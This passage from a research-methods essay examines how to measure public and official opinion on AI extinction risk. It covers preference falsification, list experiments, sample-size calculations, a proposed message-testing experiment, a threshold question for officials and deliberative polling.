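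If the surveys by AI Impacts and by O'Donovan and colleagues were both representative of AI researchers, and opinion didn't change between them, then at least 46 percent of researchers would put the risk at 5 percent or more and still name something else as their main worry. If replies about control, advanced AI and disempowerment were counted with those about extinction, the minimum would be about 40 percent. American voters showed a similar gap between belief and priority in *The Argument*'s poll.

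Surveys also use "catastrophe" for very different events. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a greater than 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic outcomes. These experts were also considering financial losses and harms such as loss of privacy, whereas the security professionals, whose answers sound far less alarming, had to imagine more than 10 million deaths.

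AI researchers and security professionals may really differ in how likely they think extinction is. Half of the AI researchers gave at least 5 percent, while most security professionals gave less than 1 percent. The wording could explain some of the gap, because the researchers' question included disempowerment and the security professionals' question had a 50-year limit. The rest could come from expertise, from who chose to reply, or from professional habits, since people who plan for wars may be used to dangers that someone manages to contain. To find out, a pollster would have to ask both groups identical questions in the same month, starting with the open question about their main worry so that later questions can't influence the answers. The pollster would then ask for the chance of extinction alone, with a single deadline and a scale that separates "zero" from "below 1 percent", and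 finally whether the possibility deserves to be taken seriously.

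## Measuring views that people keep private or misjudge in others

Ruth has never told anyone at her school about the radio interview because she thinks the teachers would laugh. Suppose three of them also heard it, found it unsettling, and kept quiet for the same reason. A visitor to the staff room would think nobody there took extinction from AI seriously, and each of the four would think the same of the others.

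The economist Timur Kuran calls this kind of silence *preference falsification*, when social pressure leads people to express a view in public that differs from the one they hold in private. Ruth's guess about the teachers is a *second-order belief*, a belief about what other people believe. Psychologists call it *pluralistic ignorance* when most members of a group make the same mistake about what the group thinks. Silence and mistaken guesses reinforce each other, because people who hear nobody mention a view assume it's rare and don't mention it either.

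An official has more to lose than Ruth. He may expect voters to mock him or colleagues to stop trusting his judgement. MIRI reports that some politicians praised the book only in private, which would fit that expectation.

Such a silence can end suddenly. Suppose ten officials all take the warning seriously. One will say so whatever the others do, a second will once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on. Soon all ten will have spoken. But if the first official also waited for one colleague, nobody would speak, although their beliefs would be the same. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, mention accounts of the fall of the Berlin Wall in which small protests in Leipzig set off the revolution by showing East Germans how many others disliked the regime.

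Blair and colleagues argue that a sensitive topic distorts someone's answer only if four conditions hold. The respondent must have in mind someone whose reaction matters, think that person could learn the answer, think they know which answer that person prefers, and expect bad consequences for giving a different one. A member of the public has little to fear from an anonymous web survey, but a congressional aide who opens the same survey on a work computer may meet all four conditions. The preferred answer also depends on who is listening, so an official at a dinner with people who fear superintelligence might exaggerate his concern.

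### What Americans think other Americans think

The best evidence on second-order beliefs comes from studies of other issues. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, surveyed 6,119 American adults in April and May 2021. Respondents estimated what percentage of Americans worried about climate change and what percentage supported each of four policies. The researchers compared these estimates with Yale University polls from the same year that described the policies in the same words.

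| View | Share who held it | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat worried about climate change | 66% | 43.3% |
| Support a carbon tax | 67% | 36.6% |
| Support wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43.4% |
| Support fully renewable electricity by 2035 | 66% | 39.5% |
| Support a Green New Deal | 66% | 37.9% |

On each item, between 79 and 88 percent of respondents underestimated support. Republicans guessed lower than Democrats, but even Democrats thought supporters were a minority. Education made little difference, as people with doctorates were off by 27 points on average and people who hadn't finished high school by 28.

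Part of the gap may come from people who had no idea and picked a round number. Many guesses clustered around 50 percent, which is 30 points too low for a policy with 80 percent support. But this can't explain the whole gap, because the average guesses were nearer 40 than 50. Acquiescence may also have inflated the Yale figures. Sparkman and colleagues reply that any wording that inflates support should inflate the guesses too. That may not be true, because someone estimating how many Americans want a carbon tax may not be thinking about how many will say yes to a pollster. Still, it would take a lot of acquiescence to produce gaps of 23 to 37 points.

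Sparkman and colleagues cite earlier research linking this kind of misperception to people's reluctance to discuss climate change, but they didn't measure reluctance themselves. They also write that people's perceptions of public opinion tend to lag decades behind actual opinion, particularly when opinion has changed recently and laws haven't. AI could be such a case.

### What politicians and their aides think voters think

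For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), Broockman and Skovron collected 3,765 survey responses from American politicians in 2012 and 2014. Their main evidence comes from 1,858 state legislators and candidates, who estimated opinion in their own districts in 2014. The researchers compared these estimates with district figures they had calculated from a large national survey.

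Politicians from both parties overestimated support for conservative positions, by more than 20 points on gun control. In districts where most people favoured same-sex marriage, Republican politicians thought on average that their constituents opposed it by three to one. Politicians' estimates were higher where true support was higher, but they were too far to the right almost everywhere. Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians misjudge opinion because of who contacts them. In 2008, Republicans were 39 percent more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office.

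Congressional aides also misjudge public opinion. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports a survey emailed in August 2016 to the most senior aides in every House and Senate office, of whom 101 answered, a response rate of 9.6 percent. Each aide used a slider to estimate what share of constituents would agree with each of five policies. Ninety-one percent underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78 percent did so for limits on carbon dioxide. Aides who had more contact with business and conservative groups were less accurate. That's only a correlation, but AI companies lobby too, and aides who hear mostly from them may misjudge what voters think about AI.

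On repealing Barack Obama's health law, however, every Democratic aide guessed public support too low, and nearly every Republican aide guessed it too high. A later study, described in an interview in the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public*, similarly found that elites tend to assume the public agrees with them, and found less evidence of a general conservative bias.

If the same is true of AI, an aide who privately takes the warning of extinction seriously may think voters do too. In that case, fear of voters wouldn't explain his silence, though fear of colleagues or journalists still could. An aide who finds the warning absurd would assume voters agree with him, and might tell his boss that they do.

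Officials' mistakes about what voters think may be easy to correct. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a few dozen calls from constituents, or a single poll, changed how legislators voted. But before sending officials a poll, a campaigner should find out whether they overestimate or underestimate how many voters fear extinction. If they overestimate it, the true figure will make them less interested.

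### The question nobody seems to have asked about AI

There doesn't seem to be a published study of what people think others believe about extinction from AI. Surveys ask people for their own views. For example, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how strongly people in seven countries agreed that AI requires regulation, which doesn't show how many others they think agree.

The climate results can't fill this gap, because people might misjudge each other's views on AI in the opposite direction. In *The Argument*'s poll, 27 percent of voters thought extinction from AI was likely. If voters who had no idea guessed 50 percent, they would overestimate how common the belief is. Openness may be much more widespread than belief, so people could overestimate belief and still underestimate openness.

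A pollster could find out with one extra question:

> Out of every 100 adults in this country, how many do you think would say that human extinction from AI is a possibility we should take seriously?

The same survey should ask respondents for their own view in the same words, so that the pollster can compare the average guess of how many people hold a view with the share who actually do. A random half of respondents should guess first, in case stating their own view influences the guess. A matching question about pandemics would show whether people misjudge concern about AI in particular or about disasters in general. Officials should guess separately about their constituents and their colleagues, because a poll of voters won't reassure an official who fears looking foolish to colleagues.

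### How a list experiment works

Comparing guesses with the true share only works if people are honest about their own views. A *list experiment* estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without any of them revealing it. For extinction from AI, it could go like this:

1. Write four statements that nobody would mind agreeing with.
2. Divide respondents into two groups at random. Show one group the four statements, and show the other group the same four plus the sensitive one, in random order.
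3. Ask everyone *how many* of the statements they agree with, but not which ones.
4. Subtract the first group's average from the second group's.

The second group might see this list:

> - A pandemic worse than COVID-19 could happen in my lifetime.
> - The government should spend more on space exploration.
> - The government should spend less on space exploration.
> - People will be living on Mars by 2040.
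> - Human extinction from AI is a possibility we should take seriously.

If the group shown four statements agrees with 1.7 on average and the group shown those four plus the statement about AI agrees with 2.0, about 30 percent of people agree with the AI statement. Someone who answers "two" hasn't revealed whether the AI statement was one of them. Only an answer of zero or five would reveal a person's view of it, so the list needs one statement that most people accept, one that few accept, and ideally two that hardly anyone would accept together.

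Blair and colleagues illustrate the method with a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election. The control group said how many of four ordinary campaign events had happened to them, such as seeing posters where they lived. A second group's list added receiving money from a party or politician, and a third group's added voting for someone because of such a payment. The three averages, calculated from the printed answers, are 1.73, 1.93 and 1.96. Subtracting the control group's average from the other two gives estimates that about 20 percent of voters received money and about 23 percent voted for someone because of it.

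The estimated share of people who voted because of a payment was higher than the estimated share who received one, which is impossible. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the contradiction is probably noise. But the estimate of bought votes was still clearly higher than the figure from asking directly, which suggests that people had been hiding that their votes were bought.

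The subtraction is valid only if people count honestly and the extra statement doesn't change how they answer the others. A respondent who types "two" just to get to the next page violates the first assumption. Blair and colleagues tested the second assumption in the 166 list experiments they could check, and 160 passed, though researchers may be less likely to publish the failures. The method also assumes that respondents have a private view to reveal, and a voter who has never thought about extinction from AI has none.

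### What the secrecy costs

Suppose that 30 percent of people hold the sensitive view and 1,000 take part. If everyone answers a direct question honestly, the standard error, which is about half the margin of error, is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000) = 0.0145, or about 1.5 percentage points

In a list experiment with two groups of 500, the answers to the four harmless statements add noise. If the control group's counts have a standard deviation of one statement, their variance is 1. The sensitive statement adds 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to the other group's variance, assuming that it's unrelated to the rest. The standard error is then

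√(1/500 + 1.21/500) = 0.0665, or about 6.7 points

The 95% interval around an estimate of 30 percent would run from 17 to 43 percent. Because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, matching the direct question's precision would take about 21 times as many people, or 21,000. Blair and colleagues put the usual figure at about 14 times, because answers to the lists they reviewed varied somewhat less.

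The two opposed statements about space reduce the spread of answers, because most people will agree with exactly one of them. Researchers can also give everyone two lists and add the sensitive statement to one of them at random, which roughly halves the variance. Even then, the method is about ten times as expensive as a direct question in this example.

### When people hide enough to justify it

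When people hide their views, a list experiment can be more accurate than a direct question, even though its estimates are noisier. Blair and colleagues calculated that a list experiment is the better choice when direct answers are off by more than 5.6 points in a survey of 1,000 people, or 3.9 points in a survey of 2,000 (figures corrected in a later *Errata* note). The error in direct answers would have to exceed 16 points for a survey of 1,000 people to have a good chance of detecting that people hide their views.

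They then compared direct questions with list experiments in 264 cases. Where researchers had expected people to under-report something, the direct answers were too low by 3.5 points on average, according to the *Errata*. People under-reported selling their votes by about 8 points and over-reported support for authoritarian governments by about 14. They were surprised to find no clear sign that people hid racial, religious or anti-gay prejudice. They estimate that asking directly would probably have given a more accurate result in 98 of the 264 cases.

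Americans who tell a pollster that AI might kill everyone risk some embarrassment, but not legal punishment. If the hidden share is close to the average of 3.5 points, a pollster with 1,000 respondents should ask directly. People may also be hiding skepticism rather than openness. *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism* suggests, based on list experiments in Germany and the United States, that some people hide their doubts about climate change. As concern about AI becomes more respectable, some people may start to exaggerate it.

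Officials have stronger reasons to hide their views, but there are too few of them for a list experiment to give a precise estimate. With 111 respondents, as in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, the standard error in the example would be 20 points. If all 535 members of Congress took part, a direct question would have no sampling error, but a list experiment would still have a standard error of about 9 points, because chance decides who gets which list. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues ran a list experiment on congressional aides and estimated that 45 percent had changed their minds about legislation after a group gave their boss a campaign contribution. If all 101 aides answered and their list had a typical spread, the margin of error was about 36 points in either direction.

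A list experiment could still be right for officials who might lose their jobs for answering honestly. It would give only a very rough estimate, but Blair and colleagues point out that protecting participants can be worth the loss of precision.

### Cheaper ways to find hidden views

It takes little effort to let people answer without being seen or overheard. Researchers have used secret ballots, screens between interviewer and respondent, and recorded questions played through headphones. Blair and colleagues note that such methods can reduce bias without adding noise when the respondent is worried about the interviewer or a bystander. They help less if an official fears a leak, because the researcher can often still connect names to answers. A paper ballot with no name on it, dropped into a box at the end of a briefing, would prevent that.

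To test whether people answer differently in front of an interviewer, a pollster could randomly assign them to an interview or a form they fill in alone. With 500 people in each group, and 30 percent of each group expressing the view, the difference would have a standard error of about 2.9 points, less than half that of a list experiment with the same total number of people. The security survey can't provide this test because only 16 people were interviewed, and they weren't randomly assigned to an interview.

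Another option is to ask people about their colleagues. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues worried that aides would play down unpopular influences on their advice, so they also asked which considerations *other* offices had used to persuade them. The two sets of answers largely matched. But for a view that people hide, a question like "How many of your colleagues take extinction from AI seriously?" fails exactly when it's most needed, because the respondent has been fooled along with everyone else. It's better to ask about something the respondent has witnessed:

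> In the past three months, has a colleague told you privately that they take the possibility of human extinction from AI seriously?

The answers can show that private conversations are happening in an office where nobody speaks publicly, but not how many people are having them, because several respondents may have the same talkative colleague in mind.

Endorsement experiments, which EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* describes, avoid asking the sensitive question. Everyone rates the same policy, but some people are also told who supports it. Researchers have used this method to measure sympathy for militant groups. A pollster could ask officials about mandatory safety tests for AI and tell a random half that the proposal comes from people who warn of human extinction. Lower support in that half would mean that being associated with the warning hurts the proposal, but it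 wouldn't show how many officials privately share the concern.

The most direct test of preference falsification is to vary whether answers will be public. Suppose a researcher writes to 400 state legislators, chosen at random, to ask whether extinction from AI deserves to be taken seriously. Half of them, again chosen by chance, get a promise of confidentiality. The other half learn that the researcher will publish their answers under their names, which has to be true. The results might look like this:

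| | Confidential | Published by name |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 200 | 200 |
| Answered | 60 | 30 |
| Said yes | 40 | 12 |
| Yes, as a share of those who answered | 67% | 40% |
| Yes, as a share of those invited | 20% | 6% |

These figures are invented. The last row is the safest comparison, because the prospect of publication will change both who answers and what they say. The 14-point gap has a margin of error of about 6 points, so even a modest study could detect it.

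Some legislators avoid putting anything on the record, whatever the subject. The researcher should therefore send the same two versions of the letter to another 400 legislators, but with a question about pandemics. If publication lowered the figure by 4 points for pandemics and by 14 for extinction from AI, the 10-point difference would suggest that legislators find extinction from AI in particular risky to discuss in public.

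## A complete study design with sample sizes

An experiment that compares a blunt extinction warning with a warning about jobs or children needs a detailed plan and thousands of participants. There are too few officials for the same experiment, so they need a shorter one with a single question. This section proposes both experiments, plus a weekend event for people who want to hear the whole argument.

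### What people would read

Researchers would randomly assign each member of a probability sample to one of four groups. Everyone would read about 400 words, which takes around two minutes.

| Group | First 250 words | Last 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | How a town reopened its railway station | A passage about garden birds |
| Extinction warning | Companies are trying to build superintelligence, and if one succeeds it will probably kill everyone | The same passage about birds |
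| Familiar harm | AI is taking people's jobs (half the group) or harming children (the other half) | The same passage about birds |
| Extinction warning with rebuttal | The same extinction warning | A critic explains why this won't happen |

The passage about birds offsets the length of the rebuttal, which would otherwise make the fourth group spend more time reading than the others.

Each side should write its own text, so that no side can complain that the organisers gave it a weak one. MIRI could write the extinction warning, the Seismic Foundation the texts about jobs and children, and a researcher who thinks the warning is overblown the rebuttal. An outsider should check all the texts for false claims.

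The texts also need to match in form, because a story about one child and a general argument about superintelligence differ in form as well as subject. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a tool that helps people write stories about how a policy might affect their own lives. It cites earlier research suggesting that stories that dwell on a single case may not change what people think of the system behind it, and that such stories work best when the cause seems credible and typical. So the texts should either all tell a story or all make an argument. Each side should write three versions, and each reader should get one at random.

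If a famous scientist delivers the extinction warning and an unknown parent delivers the one about children, the study will partly measure fame. The same three people, perhaps a computer scientist, a retired general and a schoolteacher, should therefore each introduce a third of the texts in every group. This also stops the result from depending on one person. It won't show which messenger is best, because each would have about 620 readers per group and the study would probably miss differences between messengers smaller than seven percentage points.

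Two minutes is much less than the hour Soares had at Harvard. If the warning has no effect, that finding will apply only to short texts, and a book or a long conversation might still work.

### From reading more to writing a letter

1. A few weeks beforehand, everyone answers a survey on several subjects, which includes a question about extinction from AI among questions about other risks.
2. They read their text, then say in a few words what it was about.
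3. They can read a longer article arguing that AI could kill everyone, or skip it and finish early for the same pay.
4. They say whether extinction from AI is a possibility we should take seriously, and how likely they think it is.
5. They get a link to a form for writing to their representative in Congress about AI. Only letters that they actually send count.
6. A month later they answer another general survey. It starts by asking for the country's two most important issues, then repeats the questions about extinction.

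Everyone gets the same article and the same form, including those who read about the railway station. With the writers' permission, two people who don't know which text each writer read should sort the letters by what the writer asks for.

Respondents answer the question about important issues a month after reading about AI, because an answer given straight afterwards would not be unprompted. The delay also shows whether any change in belief lasts.

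Researchers who measure only one outcome could misjudge how open Ruth, the school office manager, is to the warnings, because she might read the whole article but never send a letter.

The probability sample is expensive, but results can depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares two earlier surveys that asked about the Center for AI Safety's statement in identical words. In July 2023, 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed with it, but in 2024 only about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. The surveys were a year apart, so the gap isn't purely due to who took part. Still, a researcher who tested messages only on students would have to assume that voters respond the same way.

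### How many people it takes

In *The Argument*'s poll, 27 percent of voters thought extinction from AI was likely. Suppose the warning raises this to 32 percent. The number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, which means that if the warning did nothing, the study would wrongly report an effect one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the *power* at 80 percent, which means that if the rise is real, the study will detect it four times out of five. For this example,

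n = 7.84 × (0.1971 + 0.2176) / 0.05² ≈ 1,300

If 70 percent of people come back after a month, each group must start with about 1,860 people (1,300 / 0.7), for a total of 7,440 across the four groups.

The same formula shows what the study could detect. The 6 percent figure for people who rank AI among their top two issues also comes from *The Argument*'s poll, but the 2 percent figure for people who would write a letter anyway is a guess.

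| Difference to detect | Needed per group | Must start per group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in extinction: 27% against 32% | 1,300 | 1,860 |
| Belief in extinction: 27% against 30% | 3,550 | 5,070 |
| AI among top two issues: 6% against 9% | 1,200 | 1,720 |
| Sent a letter: 2% against 4% | 1,140 | 1,140 |
| Belief after two different warnings: 30% against 32% | 8,380 | 11,970 |

Letters need no allowance for dropouts, because the researchers can count them whether or not the writer returns. If the extinction and jobs texts both work, the difference between them will probably be small, and a study of this size will often miss it (see the last row). Finding no significant difference would therefore be weak evidence that the two messages work equally well.

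A five-point rise may be optimistic for two minutes of reading. In AI Impacts' main poll, people's average estimate of the risk rose by only 1.3 points after they read one argument, though that is a different measure. But a small effect that fades within weeks wouldn't help a campaign much, so five points is a reasonable target. If the study found no difference after a month, its 95% interval would run from about −3.4 to +3.4 points, narrow enough to rule out a large effect.

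Weighting the sample to match the population would lower its precision. Annenberg's panel had a design effect of 1.67, and with the same weighting, 1,300 people would have to become 2,170. The survey from a few weeks earlier can win most of this back. If people's answers before and after have a correlation of r, adjusting for the earlier answer multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². Annenberg found a correlation of 0.64 on AI's impact on the country, which would give

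1.67 × (1 − 0.64²) = 0.99

so the loss and the gain would cancel out. Answers about extinction may be less stable, though. A cautious team would recruit more people, or drop the familiar-harm group and give up on comparing the two kinds of warning.

Dropouts can also bias the result. If 70 percent of the railway readers return but only 60 percent of those who read the extinction warning do, the extra dropouts may be people the warning annoyed. The researchers should report the return rate for each group and compare the earlier answers of people who returned and people who didn't.

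### One main test

With three messages to compare with the unrelated text, and five outcomes, there are 15 tests. If no message had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 0.54

The outcomes are related, so the true chance would be lower, but still far above 5 percent.

Correcting for the number of tests can change a conclusion a lot. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, re-examined 162 comparisons of how elites and ordinary people respond to the same experiments. Kertzer had found a significant difference in 39 of them, but only 19 remained significant after the correction.

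The simplest correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. With five outcomes, each test would have to pass at 1 percent, and the required sample would rise from 1,300 to about 1,940 per group. Naming one main test in advance and keeping the full 5 percent for it requires fewer people. The main test should be whether the extinction warning makes people more likely than the unrelated text does to say, a month later, that the possibility deserves to be taken seriously. This is the closest of the five outcomes to openness. Nobody has a good starting figure for it, but with 1,300 people per group, the study could detect a difference of 5.5 points even if answers split evenly, which is the hardest case.

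The researchers can apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Kertzer used, to the other 14 tests together. They rank the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with 5 percent × 1/14, the second with 5 percent × 2/14, and so on. They then find the largest p-value below its limit and count it and every smaller one as significant. On average, about 5 percent or fewer of the significant results should be false alarms.

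The team should publish the texts, questions, main test and sample size before anyone takes part. Soares and the Seismic Foundation should publish their predictions at the same time.

### A threshold question for officials

Field has already run an experiment in which AI experts were randomly assigned to read one of four passages. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article that avoided existential risk. The design was sensible, but with 111 participants, only about 28 people read each passage. Groups that small can reliably detect only differences of about 37 points, and few texts change people's views that much.

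Officials would therefore skip the texts and answer a randomised threshold question:

> Suppose the government's own experts concluded that there was a [1 / 25] percent chance of AI killing all or nearly all humans in the next 20 years. Which of these would you support?
>
> - Requiring AI companies to report dangerous incidents
> - Letting a federal agency block the release of an AI model
> - An international ban on building superintelligence
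> - Shutting down the largest AI data centres now, without waiting for other countries
> - None of these

The researchers randomly assign each official to see a probability of either 1 or 25 percent. An official who saw both would notice what the study was testing and might feel obliged to support more at the higher figure. After recording the first answer, the researchers can ask about other probabilities to find each official's threshold, but they should report these later answers separately.

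This question tests the forum commenter's prediction that officials who believed in a 25 percent chance of extinction would send in the FBI. It measures only what officials say they would do, and they may not believe the hypothetical experts, so a follow-up question should ask how credible they found the scenario.

The measures must leave room for disagreement. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 96 percent of security professionals said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. If that requirement were on the list, nearly everyone would choose it at either probability. The researchers should also shuffle the measures; that survey didn't shuffle its answer options.

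With equal groups of n people and opinion split about evenly, the smallest difference that a study can reliably detect is roughly

2.8 × √(0.5 / n)

With 50 officials in each group, the smallest detectable gap is 28 points. If 36 percent supported a ban at a 1 percent risk and 64 percent did at a 25 percent risk, the study would probably detect the difference. It would miss a true gap of 20 points about half the time. Adding two more probabilities would leave 25 people in each group and raise the smallest detectable gap to 40 points, so the question should use only two probabilities.

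### Finding the officials

The researchers need a list of names before they send the first invitation. They could list the person responsible for technology policy in each of the 535 congressional offices. Or they could use the Senate's published confirmations to list everyone who has held a Senate-confirmed post at the Departments of Defense, State, Energy or Homeland Security since 2009. For each name, they record whether the person answered, refused, passed the survey to someone else or never replied.

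Dietrich and colleagues (2021), in *How to Make Elite Experiments Work in International Relations*, give advice on surveying people like these. They recommend testing few treatments, piloting the survey and allowing several months for recruitment, which is likely to take the most time. Anti-corruption rules prevent many officials from accepting payment, but the ones they dealt with were eager to see results, so a briefing may be a better reward than a gift card. A respected policy organisation can improve the response rate, though it will probably want a say in the questions. In one of their examples, a researcher met 120 NATO officials and military representatives over six months and gave each a five-minute experiment on paper before an interview.

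Duck of Minerva's *Elite Experiments* (2021) adds that elites were more willing to take part when they understood the benefits and when promises of anonymity and approval from an ethics board made them feel safe. But anonymity can limit which groups a study can compare. One of the researchers behind the NATO-style guidelines had promised not to identify aid agencies, and also had too few people from each to compare them. A team that wants to compare serving and former officials therefore has to say so in the invitation.

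Even with good advice, recruiting enough congressional aides would be hard. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues got answers from 9.6 percent of the senior aides they emailed. At that rate, one invitation to each of the 535 offices would produce about 51 answers, half of what the 28-point test needs.

### Substitutes for serving officials

The easiest way to get a larger sample is to survey state legislators, because there are about 7,400 of them. About 30 percent have responded to postal surveys, compared with about 10 percent to online ones. A 30 percent response would give about 1,110 people in each group, enough to detect a gap as small as 6 points. But state legislators don't negotiate treaties, so they may give less considered answers about an international ban than about state AI laws.

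A broader definition of "elite" also allows larger samples. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) draws on seven surveys with a total of 4,852 foreign policy elites, or nearly 700 per survey. Splitting 700 people into two groups would lower the smallest detectable gap to about 11 points. Surveys of this kind reach such numbers by including academics, journalists and think-tank staff. Some of these people will hold office one day, but most can currently only advise.

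Former officials know how the government makes decisions, but they have less to lose now, so they may support measures they would have resisted in their old jobs. Congressional staff are closer to current decisions and often shape what members of Congress hear, so their views are worth knowing even when the member they work for disagrees. The study could include both groups but should report them separately.

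The cheapest substitute for an elite sample is the public. *Elitism versus Populism* reports experiments on American politicians and the public that found little difference in undemocratic attitudes. Kertzer found that, after correction, elites and the public responded significantly differently in only 12 percent of comparisons. However, Guntermann and Lenz point out that most of the experiments may not have affected anyone, which would make the two groups appear to respond in the same way. Of the 139 treatments they considered relevant, only 28 had a significant effect on the public and 30 on elites.

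Guntermann and Lenz found that the public responded significantly differently from elites in 19 of the 30 treatments that affected elites. That may exaggerate the difference, because chance has often inflated the effects that reach significance in small samples. But it's still reason enough not to use the public as a stand-in for officials on a question this unusual.

Asking ordinary people to imagine they are officials doesn't solve the problem. Dietrich and colleagues describe a study in which telling people to think like a leader mostly made hawks more hawkish and doves more dovish.

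The researchers could check this directly by asking the public the threshold question at the end of the one-month survey, again choosing the probability at random, and comparing the answers with those of officials. With only 50 officials per group, though, the study could miss a 20-point difference between the two populations, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that none exists.

### A weekend with both sides

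All of this measures how people respond to a short message. They might respond differently after hearing both sides and having time to think. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed the *deliberative poll* to measure such changes. Organisers survey a random sample, give its members a balanced briefing, and bring them together for a weekend. Participants discuss the issue in small moderated groups, question experts who disagree, and answer the same survey again.

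Opinions can change a great deal. In a series of deliberative polls for Texas electricity companies in the late 1990s, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from about half to more than four-fifths. In 2019, more than 500 American voters met for a long weekend called America in One Room. Among Republicans there, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live and work in the US legally fell from about 80 to 40 percent. A control group that stayed at home changed much less. Neither example was about a danger as unfamiliar as extinction from AI, but the second shows that even opinions tied to party loyalty can change.

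For AI, the organisers would recruit 1,000 people willing to attend and use chance to invite 500 of them. The other 500 would answer both surveys from home. People in the same discussion group influence each other, so they count as fewer independent answers. In groups of 12, with a correlation of 0.05 between members' answers, the 500 participants would provide about as much information as

500 / (1 + 11 × 0.05) ≈ 320

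people. The event could then reliably detect a difference of about 10 points, which is a lot for a leaflet but not for a weekend.

The briefing is the easiest part to get wrong. Both sides should approve it, but they may overlook wording that slants it, such as describing an AI system as "wanting" something. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), people answered questions about AI, including on loss of human control, and wrote about AI in their own words, both before and after reading briefing packets that differed in how human they made AI sound. The organisers could test their own briefing the same way before the event.

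A deliberative poll shows what people might think after considering the subject for a weekend, which most voters will never do. It's therefore better evidence of whether people still find the warning persuasive after examining it than of what a campaign would achieve. It could also separate openness from belief more clearly than the main experiment. For example, participants might leave thinking extinction less likely than before, but more convinced that the government should prepare for it.

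### What each result would mean

The table covers the results that would matter most to the two camps. "Higher" and "lower" are relative to the people who read the unrelated text.

| Result | Claim it would support | Claim it would weaken |
|---|---|---|
| After the extinction warning, more people take the possibility seriously, and still do a month later | A blunt warning can get a fair hearing | People push the warning away |
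| The share is higher on the day but not a month later | People will listen, but one short warning doesn't last | A single blunt warning is enough |
| The share is lower after the extinction warning | Blunt warnings put people off | The public is ready for the blunt version |
| The warning raises the share alone, but not with the rebuttal | People are open to it until a critic replies | The warning can hold its own in a public debate |
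| Belief rises, but AI stays out of people's top two issues | The public is open to the warning but won't make it a priority | Believing the warning is enough to make people care |
| The texts on jobs and children produce more letters asking for a ban on superintelligence | Campaigns should start with familiar harms | Only talk of extinction builds support for a ban |
| Those texts produce more letters, but only about jobs and children | Familiar harms move people to act on those harms | Concern about familiar harms carries over to superintelligence |
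| Many more officials support a shutdown at 25 percent than at 1 percent | Officials' estimates of the risk are holding them back | Officials would resist drastic measures whatever the risk |
| Few officials support a shutdown at either probability | Something other than the estimated risk is stopping them | Convincing officials of a 25 percent risk would be enough |
| After a weekend of debate, fewer people expect extinction but more want precautions | People can be open to the warning without believing it | Support for precautions depends on expecting extinction |
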